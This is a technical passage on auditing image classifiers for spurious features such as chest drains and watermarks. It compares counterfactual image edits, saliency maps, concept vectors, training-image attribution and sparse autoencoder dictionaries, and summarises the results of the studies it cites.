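Step 3 includes restoring because the smallest change is often a faint mixture of unrelated pixels, which a person can't interpret. On a classifier for blond hair, the search found that darkening the hair and changing how male or female the face looked each flipped the output. The second result shows that the classifier uses a shortcut. Delzer and Bender call an edit "true" if it changes the core feature and "false" if it flips the output by changing something else, so an auditor looks for false edits.

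A search for image changes that flip a classifier's output can succeed by adding noise too faint to see. Such a flip exposes a real weakness but doesn't show the auditor which feature of the scene the model relies on. As a control, Bender and colleagues trained a second network, with different starting weights, to imitate the classifier, and checked whether each change flipped that network's output too. Noise tuned to one network's weights usually doesn't flip the other's output. They tested this method on a smile classifier, using data to which they had added a copyright tag that correlated with the label.

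| Search method | Images flipped | Flips that carry over | Images with a flip that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% |
| The 2025 method | 94.0% | 100% | 94% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. DiME does almost as well as the new method in the first column, but nearly nine out of ten of its flips were specific to one network. The control isn't perfect, since some noise patterns fool many networks at once. An auditor should therefore also look at randomly chosen pairs, not only the most convincing ones.

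Speed was the other problem, because the search runs the diffusion model many times per image. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, replaced it in January with a direct calculation. Their method turns the image into an embedding z, splits the embedding space into directions that each stand for roughly one feature, and approximates the classifier's score as a weighted sum w·z. To reverse the score along one direction v, it adds

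δ = −2 (w·z) / (w·v) × v

If the score is 3 and each unit along v adds 0.5, the method moves the embedding 12 units backwards and the score becomes −3. A diffusion model then turns the new embedding into an image, using a separate code to keep details such as the pose.

Bender and Morik tested this on classifiers trained on data in which a planted feature agreed with the label in 98% of the images. When the label was blond hair and the planted feature was the person's sex, 42% of the new method's attempts produced a flip that carried over to an imitating network, compared with 92% for the 2025 search. But the new method made about 12 images per second, compared with 0.02 for the search, so 1,000 images would take less than a minute and a half instead of 14 hours.

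When a direction hardly affects the classifier, w·v is close to zero, so the formula gives an enormous step and the result may no longer look like a real image. An extended version, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026), instead stops at the largest or smallest value that the feature takes in real images. On microscope images of tissue in which the hospital perfectly predicted the presence of a tumour during training, 58% of attempts produced a flip that carried over, but the speed fell to about one image every three seconds.

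### How far a search can go beyond the list

Pasting a drain tests reliance on drains. If the model also relies on heart-monitor cables and nobody has thought of them, the model can pass every drain test and still be unsafe. The October 2026 method addresses this by trying thousands of features without being told which to suspect. It uses a public dictionary of 6,144 features for everyday photographs, which a sparse autoencoder extracted from CLIP, and proceeds in four steps:

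1. Select the few features that best predict the classifier's output.
2. Change each of them in many images, and keep the edits that should flip the output according to the simplified score.
3. Draw the edited images and run the real classifier on them.
4. Count a flip only if the classifier's output changed and the intended feature moved in the intended direction, then rank the features by this count.

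On a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, rail tracks ranked second among the features and graffiti ranked third. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found graffiti, but the tracks were a new discovery, with 40 confirmed flips.

In another test, Bender and colleagues planted a feature by choosing training images in which jets of water appeared with fireboats but not with lifeboats. The water jet ranked first. The simplified score predicted 444 flips for it, of which 109 occurred with the real classifier and 92 passed the final check. A feature labelled "hertfordshire" had the second most predicted flips, 309, but only 4 passed the final check. Without the last two steps, an auditor would have spent time on a feature that made almost no difference.

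The researchers selected the training images using the dictionary's own water-jet feature, so the dictionary was certain to contain the feature the method had to find. This makes the experiment a weaker test of discovery. The method can't rank a heart-monitor cable if the dictionary has no entry for it, and a dictionary built from everyday photographs is unlikely to have separate entries for types of medical tubing.

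A person also has to recognise the feature in the edited pairs. In SpurBreast, networks relied on the scanner's field strength, which people can't see in the images. A search might find the right edit but produce two images that look identical, and the auditor would probably dismiss the flipped prediction as noise. If such flips carry over to an imitating network, the auditor should compare them with the scanner data stored with the images before discarding them.

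Edits found by a search also isolate a feature less well than a pasted object does. Many of the rail-track edits redrew the whole scene, and some left an empty track. The classifier labelled the empty tracks "freight car", but it had to choose one of only two labels. On real photographs that showed tracks, it misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars. To measure how much the tracks themselves matter, an auditor would have to return to a named edit, erasing the rails from under real freight cars, erasing an equal area of gravel as the control, and counting how often each edit changes the label.

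## Auditing with saliency maps and other explanations

Editing images directly tests whether a model relies on a suspected feature, but the auditor must either name the feature or do the extra work of searching for one. Explanation methods seem easier because a program analyses the finished model and scores what contributed to its output. The most common result is a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the image. If the map highlights a chest drain instead of the lung, the auditor may have found a spurious feature that nobody had suspected. Other methods score named concepts or individual training images.

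### Four ways to compute a map

A gradient map shows how strongly the model's score for a class, F(x), responds to a tiny change in each pixel. For pixel i this is the absolute value of ∂F/∂x_i, and one backward pass computes this value for every pixel. Such maps are noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

A gradient can also be misleadingly small. If a drain is so obvious that a slightly fainter one would make no difference, its pixels have a gradient near zero, even if erasing the drain would reverse the diagnosis. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients while the image fades in from a baseline b, usually a black picture:

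IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

The pixel scores add up to F(x) − F(b), the model's output on the image minus its output on the baseline. A pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. On a chest X-ray, air is dark and a drain is bright, so a map made with a black baseline tends to score the drain higher than the air around a collapsed lung, whichever of them the model uses.

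Grad-CAM works with the activity in one of the network's last layers. The layer consists of channels, each a small grid A_k that records where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each channel by w_k, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds the channels up and sets negative values to zero:

heat(u, v) = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k(u, v))

The result is coarse. One of the networks that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* reduced an X-ray 320 pixels wide to a grid of 10 × 10 cells. Each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, so a cell that contains a piece of drain also includes everything else in that square.

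LIME doesn't need access to the network's internals. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, makes copies with random patches blanked out, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which patches were visible, and uses each patch's weight as its score. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies for each map.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a model gives a 0.1 probability of a collapsed lung with the drain and the lung's edge both hidden, 0.8 with only the drain visible, 0.3 with only the edge, and 0.9 with both. Adding the drain raises the output by 0.7 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.65.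 The edge gets 0.15, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.8. An image has too many pixels for a program to try every order, so programs estimate the values from samples.

With any of these maps, the auditor goes through images one at a time and looks for highlighted regions that are irrelevant to the task. This is slow and can miss rare features. If a spurious feature appears in 1% of images, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen maps has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

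### Concepts and training images

A concept activation vector measures sensitivity to something the auditor can name. The auditor collects images that contain the concept, such as a drain, and others that don't, and trains a linear classifier to separate them by the network's activity h in some layer. The classifier's weights form a vector v that points in the "more drain" direction. The sensitivity of a class score to the concept is then

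S = ∇_h F(h) · v

TCAV, the standard version of this method, reports the share of a class's images for which S is positive. The linear classifier alone would show only that the network represents drains. The gradient adds evidence about whether the network relies on them, but it measures the effect of a small change in the network's activity, not the effect of removing a real drain. The images with and without drains should have the same mix of diagnoses, because if most images with drains show collapsed lungs and most of the others don't, v will partly point towards "more collapse".

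Training-image ranking asks which training images shaped a particular output. One version, based on influence functions, estimates how the error ℓ on a test image x_t would change if a training image x_i had slightly more weight in training:

I(x_t, x_i) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

The gradients are taken with respect to the network's weights, and H describes how the training error curves around their final values. An auditor who suspects that the network relies on the drain can pick an X-ray with a drain and check whether the most influential training images have drains too. In the archive of 1,000 X-rays, finding drains in those images would be weak evidence, because 98% of the collapsed lungs have a drain anyway. The auditor would have to compare the share of images with drains among the most influential ones with the share in the whole class.

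### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues tested these methods on models whose faults they had created. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. In each experiment they added one of three features to the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They called a model spurious if its spurious score for a planted feature was above 0.85, and normal if its scores for all three features were below 0.1 in every class.

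They then compared heatmaps using SSIM, a measure of how alike two pictures look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one and anything over 0.75 a high one. They defined three measures:

- **Known-feature detection** compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the feature with an ideal map that highlights only the feature. High is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the two models' maps of ordinary images. If it is high, an auditor who doesn't have images with the feature won't notice anything wrong.
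- **False alarm** compares the two models' maps of images that contain the feature. If it is high, the normal model will look guilty too.

These are the averages for bone age. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that passes only positive signals backwards through the network.

| Feature and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known-feature detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
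| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known-feature detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The saliency maps highlighted the tag fairly well but barely highlighted the blur. They also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it. On dog photographs, the plain gradient map of a normal model scored 0.76 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, slightly higher than the 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag.

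The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can't be used to detect an unknown tag, yet a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 means that the two models' maps of ordinary images differ considerably. Judging that difference requires knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ from each other. An auditor also has only one model, and so can't see that its maps would have been different with better training data.

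TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it did not flag the normal models. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as particular joints of the hand, the scores of spurious and normal models did not differ significantly, so the results gave no sign that a concept was missing. A related method tries to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed on the stripe and the blur.

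Training-image ranking responded to all three features, including the blur, provided the test image contained the feature. But a common quality check for such rankings counts how many of the top training images share the test image's class. This count rose for the spurious models, so an auditor who used it would have trusted those models more.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

The same researchers recruited 200 people, told about half of them that the models might rely on spurious features, and asked everyone to assess dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw a model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

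| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: spurious model | Told: normal model | Told: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

When participants did not know what to look for, none of the explanations led them to conclusively reject the spurious models. SmoothGrad and TCAV made them more cautious, but their rating of 3 was only the middle of the scale. Participants shown training images were equally lukewarm about good and bad models. Among participants who had been told what to look for, only the TCAV group rejected the spurious models.

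A one-point difference calls for some caution, because participants who had been warned but saw no explanation rated the spurious models higher than the normal ones. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and about half of the 200 had little or no familiarity with the field. Experienced auditors might do better, though in the measurements above the maps provided little information they could use.

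Bad explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants who saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier predicted its decisions less accurately than participants who saw no explanation. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

### Heat on whatever stands out

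*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the false alarms. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same correlation but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

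The researchers then applied five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a form of SHAP, to the same test photographs with and without a watermark. For each map, they divided the average heat in the watermark's area by the average heat over the whole image. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarked images, and many of them resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that involves no model.

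Two of the five methods were versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. In 2019, this technique highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, which became a standard demonstration that heatmaps expose shortcuts. Clark and colleagues reproduced the highlighting for a network that used the watermark, but got nearly the same result for networks that didn't use it.

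A chest drain is bright and sharp-edged, so a saliency map that highlights one is weak evidence that the model relies on it. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which works with coarser patterns. In the hospital study by Chapagai and colleagues, resetting a network's final layer to random weights left its Grad-CAM maps with almost no resemblance to the originals, so these maps do depend on what the network has learned. This dependence is a minimum requirement, and a map can meet it without distinguishing a drain that affects the model's prediction from one that does not.

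### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues that explanations do contain information about unknown spurious features. They first criticised the three measures. In their simulation, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.97 for known-feature detection, against 1.00 for ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random pictures, so the two teams probably scaled or compared the maps differently. Still, the result shows that such scores mean little without a baseline.

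Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second network, the detector, which sees one explanation and must decide whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. If the detector were perfect, its average error in bits would be

error = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two kinds of explanation. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real detectors are seldom good enough for this formula, so the researchers report accuracy instead, with 50% for guessing.

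For each planted feature, the experiment used 100 spurious and 100 normal models. The detector learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind and was tested on the other 30 of each. The images were simple drawings of flat shapes or of solids in a coloured room.

| Images and planted feature | Heatmaps | Training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
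| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| Solids, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| Solids, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| Solids, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

For the solids, the detector was almost always right even when the image lacked the planted feature and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues say people can't see any obvious sign of a fault in such maps.

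The finding is real, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to discover unknown features. The detector was trained on 70 models with the same fault it was meant to detect, and an auditor would have to suspect a feature, such as a drain, before building models that rely on it. The researchers also trained a separate detector for each feature. A more relevant test would train a detector on models that rely on squares and try it on models that rely on stripes. The detector may also have recognised a general effect of training on easier data, such as weaker gradients, rather than the reliance itself. The two teams' results are compatible, because the maps can contain information that people are unable to use.

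### Flagging single errors at a new hospital

Hospitals often consider heatmaps for a different purpose: warning a doctor that a particular output is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH, then ran both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. With up to 12 findings to look for in each X-ray, this gave 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

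The maps often highlighted the wrong place. For 520 findings in the Stanford images, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

To score how plausible a map was, the researchers calculated

E = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

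If the chest covers 60% of the image and receives 90% of the heat, E is 1.5. The researchers compared E with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the decision threshold. Each AUC in the table shows how well a score separated DenseNet-121's correct reports from its false alarms. The last column gives the change when they added E to an error detector that already used confidence and had been calibrated on NIH patients.

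| Source of images | AUC of E | AUC of confidence | Change from adding E |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Across both models and all sources, the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011. For DenseNet-121, the relation between plausibility and correctness reversed between the NIH and Hanoi. At the NIH, more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps were more often right, so the same rule made the detector worse. Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of diseases, since E was close to useless for most individual findings at both places.

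Recalibrating the detector with local labels did not help it catch false alarms, although it helped with some missed findings. Those labels would be better used to adjust the decision thresholds. With the NIH threshold, DenseNet-121 detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lung tissue at the NIH but less than 1% at Stanford.

None of this measures whether heatmaps can reveal that a model generally relies on drains. Drains lie inside the chest, so a model that used only drains could produce maps that rate as highly plausible on this measure, whether its outputs were right or wrong. An auditor looking for this reliance can also combine many maps, whereas a doctor has only the current patient's map.

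### Combining many maps

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, combined saliency maps by labeling image parts such as "mane" and "watermark" with a segmentation program, averaging the saliency within each part, and then averaging across all images containing that part. They put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained a classifier on these images. The average saliency was 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. Because the watermark's position varied, sorting the maps by the location of high saliency would have split this one shortcut across several groups.

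Clark and colleagues' result suggests that a watermark attracts heat whether or not the model relies on it, so a high average for a watermark isn't enough to show reliance. Comparing models is more informative. Hinns and Martens did this with photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing, in which the setting predicted the activity. They trained one network on these photographs and another on a mixture that included unusual settings. For all three activities, the second network's maps had more heat on the person, while the first network's generally had more on rock or water. The method only works for features that the segmentation program has a name for, which rules out a blur or a scanner's noise.

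The August 2026 method by Achara and colleagues builds the comparison in. It needs a named attribute, such as the patient's sex, and a dataset in which that attribute doesn't predict the disease. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Train two extra networks on the balanced dataset, one to recognise the disease and one to recognise the attribute.
2. Make a heatmap from each of the three networks for every test image, divide it into a grid and rank the cells by heat. Call the ranks u for the audited model, v for the attribute network and w for the disease network.
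3. Remove from u and v whatever w can predict, and correlate the remainders. A high correlation means that the audited model's heat follows the attribute in ways the disease doesn't explain.
4. Work out how much each cell contributes to this correlation, do the same for the disease, and sort the images into eight recurring patterns.

In one test, 90% of the women in the training X-rays had fluid around the lungs and 90% of the men did not. The patterns tied to sex were around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while those tied to the disease were on the lungs.

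The researchers also estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. Across five datasets and two kinds of network, the riskiest 20% of images contained between 32% and 74% of the errors. For the X-rays, the figure was 40% for ResNet-50 and 57% for a transformer. For comparison, an auditor who drew the same number of X-rays from the worst group would find roughly 35–46% of ResNet-50's errors and 37–47% of the transformer's, based on the models' reported accuracy and largest gap between groups. So the maps helped find more of the transformer's errors, but not clearly more of ResNet-50's. Their practical advantage is that they can be used to rank new images that don't yet have a diagnosis.

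The grid patterns need careful reading because a cell that gets little heat from both networks still counts as agreement in the correlation. Achara and colleagues therefore warn against treating the highlighted regions as proof of what the model uses. They suggest first using slice discovery to find candidate attributes.

### Tracing outputs to regions of training images

A heatmap of a test image can't highlight something that isn't there. This matters for the most dangerous error in the drain example, a collapse that the model misses because the patient has no drain. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the cause in the training images instead. They score how similarly a training image and a test image pull on the network's weights:

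S = cos( ∇_θ ℓ(test), ∇_θ ℓ(train) )

θ denotes the weights and ℓ the error. The gradient of S with respect to the pixels of the training image then gives a heatmap of the region responsible for the connection.

In a demonstration of a new explanation method, training images of sheep had a red square in the corner and those of cows did not. The network learned to rely on the square and labelled many sheep without one as cows. For one such sheep, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the animal, which would have reassured an auditor. The new method returned training images of sheep with the square and highlighted the square in them.

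To check the heatmaps, Bacha and George kept only the hottest pixels of a training image, trained the model for one more step on this masked image, and measured the error on the connected test image. With 20% of the pixels kept, the error fell by 0.078, whereas it rose by 0.083 when the pixels were chosen at random. The advantage was statistically clear with up to 60% of the pixels kept.

The red square is an easy case, since it stands out as much as Clark and colleagues' watermark did. A useful control would be a square of another colour that appears equally often on sheep and cows. If the map highlights that square as strongly as the red one, it doesn't separate what the network learned from what is conspicuous. The method also requires the original training images, which an outside auditor may not get.

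### What a saliency audit is still good for

Heatmaps can add to the list of suspected spurious features. They work best for features that are compact, visible and unexpected, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray. To improve the chance of finding them, the auditor should average heatmap values over named parts of many images, then read individual maps from every class, including confident errors and confident correct answers. The auditor should add any odd features to the group table and the editing tests. For missed diagnoses, the auditor should also search the training images.

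TCAV has a better record than heatmaps for checking a feature the auditor already suspects. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, it detected both visible features and raised no false alarms. If a drain covers 2% of an X-ray and receives 10% of the heat in a heatmap, its relative importance is 5, but the auditor can interpret that number only by comparing it with the same measure for a model known to ignore drains. Even then, the difference between the two models may be too small to see.

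Testing a model on edited images often takes no more computation than explaining its outputs. The experiment with 400 X-rays, each tested in its original form, with a pasted drain and with a control patch, takes 1,200 runs of the model. LIME used 1,000 runs to explain a single output.

A model may rely on a spurious feature even when its saliency maps don't highlight it. Blur, scanner type and a patient's age can affect the whole image, so a map may not show them as a distinct region. If the model relies on the absence of a chest drain, there is no drain for the map to highlight. If a developer's only evidence that a model ignores drains is a set of heatmaps centred on the lungs, a reviewer should treat the question as untested.

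## Looking for features inside the network

Slice discovery can't find a spurious feature that never conflicts with the label in the available data. But a model that uses the feature must detect it in the image, so an auditor can search the network's internal activity for it without guessing beforehand what it is. Neuhaus and colleagues used principal components of this activity to search for spurious features in ImageNet. Newer methods split the activity into thousands of features that the auditor can view, name and switch off one at a time.

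### Splitting activity into a dictionary

At every layer, a vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of at least several hundred numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, such as drains, ribs and text. The usual explanation is that the network stores more features than it has numbers, and that each feature is a direction in the space of possible lists. The list for one patch is then a sum of the few features present there.

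A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these features. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this version:

z = max(0, W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activity for one patch, and z has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, usually many more than x has numbers. Each column d_j of W_dec is the direction of feature j, and x̂ is the reconstructed activity. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to make this sum small:

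‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A common variant, the top-k autoencoder, instead keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

A patch where a drain crosses a rib might come out as 3.0 × "drain" + 1.2 × "rib", with thousands of other entries at zero. Someone has to work out these names by looking at images, because the autoencoder doesn't supply them.

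### The audit in five steps

1. **Train the dictionary.** Run the model on many images, record its activity at one or more layers, and train the autoencoder on it.
2. **Rank the features.** Estimate how much each one adds to the class score F, using z_j × (∇F · d_j), and average over images. The part in brackets is the sensitivity that a concept activation vector measures, but here the direction comes from the dictionary instead of the auditor's examples.
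3. **View the images.** For each high-ranking feature, collect the images in which it is most active and highlight the patches responsible.
4. **Judge.** A person or a model decides what the feature shows and whether the label is about it.
5. **Switch the feature off.** Run the model with the feature removed and compare the outputs.

For the last step, Stevens and colleagues first record the reconstruction error, x − x̂. They then change the entry for the feature, decode the result and add the error back. If the new entry is zero, this amounts to

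x′ = x − z_j d_j

If a drain feature has an activity of 3.0 and the class score rises by 0.4 per unit along its direction, switching it off lowers the score by 1.2. Adding the reconstruction error back ensures that any change in the output comes from the feature, not from the dictionary's inaccuracy. But it also restores any information about the drain that the dictionary failed to capture, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that the model ignores drains.

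### What the dictionary leaves out

An auditor can't find a feature that the dictionary lacks, and accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary is complete. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present in each example. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared in about one of every 16 examples and the rarest in about one of 300,000. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the top-k design recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most frequent features, yet their reconstructions explained 71% of the variation in activity.

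Real images give a similar range. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the activity of DINOv3, a network that learned from unlabelled images. They counted how many of the object types outlined in ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, had a matching feature. A feature matched if its activity picked out patches of that object with an average precision of at least 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

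| Method | Object types with a match |
|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 7.9% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 7.9% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 26.4% |
| Nested autoencoder | 40.5% |
| Nested top-k autoencoder | 57.6% |

The autoencoders clearly did better than the simpler methods, but they also had more chances to match, with 16,384 features compared with 256 principal components. When DINOv3 was replaced with a network trained on images and captions, the best design matched only 9.2% of the object types, so a rate measured on one network is weak evidence of the rate on another. In photographs of fish, body parts that covered few patches were much harder to recover. The same problem could affect a thin drain or a small text marker.

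Chance also affects which features a sparse autoencoder finds. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that training the same autoencoder twice on the same model can yield different concepts. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) matched features between separately trained top-k dictionaries of DINOv2 as closely as possible and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. The paper also proposes a constrained autoencoder whose dictionaries agree much better. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects that the constrained runs all started from the same dictionary, so their agreement doesn't show that different starting points lead to the same features.

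Auditors can train several dictionaries from different starting points and pool the candidate features. If each dictionary had an independent 43% chance of containing a given feature, at least one of three would contain it 81% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because rare features tend to be missing from every dictionary.

A dictionary can also merge features that occur together. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the dictionary entry for one feature absorbed part of any other feature that correlated with it. Spurious features correlate with core features by definition, so an entry that seems to represent collapsed lungs may also partly represent the drain, and a judge could wrongly approve it. To reduce this risk, the auditor should train the dictionary on a broader set of X-rays, including some that show a drain without a collapse and some that show a collapse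 without a drain.

### Comparisons with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues also compared autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values, using the activity of language models, where nobody knows the true features. The partly random versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders on how well automatic descriptions fitted the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on tracking known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits. The results show that these common quality scores can't certify a dictionary. They don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones, because one of the partly random versions let each direction move a limited distance from its random start, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to learn.

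The evidence from vision is more favourable. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for features that respond to a whole family of ImageNet classes, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Of 491,520 autoencoder features from all layers of DINOv2, 479 matched a family almost exactly. Only 6 of the same number of random directions did, and none of the network's 61,440 individual activation values. The autoencoder features therefore did much better than chance, but only about one in a thousand matched a family.

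Using the features for classification did not consistently make models more robust. A classifier trained on DINOv2's autoencoder features instead of its original activity was more accurate on deliberately difficult photographs (61.8% against 58.2%) but less accurate on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions (66.3% against 75.2%).

### Ranking thousands of candidates

At one minute per feature, viewing a dictionary of 12,288 features would take about 200 hours, so the auditor has to rank them first. The simplest ranking measures how well each feature separates the classes. Beattie and colleagues used

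selectivity = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

which is 0 for a useless feature and 1 for one that separates the classes perfectly. They applied it to three pairs of butterfly subspecies that mimic each other. In each pair, three to five of the top five features corresponded to traits that experts already use to tell the two apart.

Ranking features by selectivity doesn't show which ones a model relies on. If drains and collapsed lungs always occur together, features for the drain and for the lung's edge can both score close to 1, whichever one the model uses. To find out which it uses, the auditor needs to measure how each feature affects the model's output.

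*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that with so many candidates, some will look predictive by chance. If 12,288 independent, meaningless features were tested on 100 positive and 100 negative images, the best would typically have an AUC of about 0.67. In the study of excavator alarms, Zhou guarded against this by ranking features on one set of data and evaluating them on another. This removes features that look predictive only by chance, but it doesn't remove spurious features, because they predict the label in both sets.

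A short list of features may cover much of what a model uses. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, recovered up to 87.8% of a medical network's performance with ten features. But the features left out could include a shortcut that matters for only a few patients.

### A language model as judge

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, automated the judging in November. They used 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert, 576 with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither. They trained a simple classifier on these images, using a weighted sum of the average activity of RAD-DINO, an existing X-ray network. They left RAD-DINO itself unchanged. On a test set with 25 patients in each group, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared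 with 56.0% when it was trained on balanced data.

The researchers trained a top-k autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activity and kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with and without a collapse. For each feature, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received the five training X-rays with the strongest activity, with the active patches highlighted. It described the feature in a phrase and scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers ran this twice with different instructions:

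- **Tube instructions** said that every collapsed lung in the training data came with a drain, and asked how specifically the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. The model classed 24 features as drains or tubes with a score of at least 8.
- **General instructions** didn't mention drains. They asked how clearly the feature marked something other than evidence of a collapse. The model gave 38 features a score of at least 8.

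The two lists shared 18 features, compared with about 8 expected if the choices had been unrelated. The general list also included heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the black strip at its lower edge. An auditor who suspected only drains would have missed these candidates.

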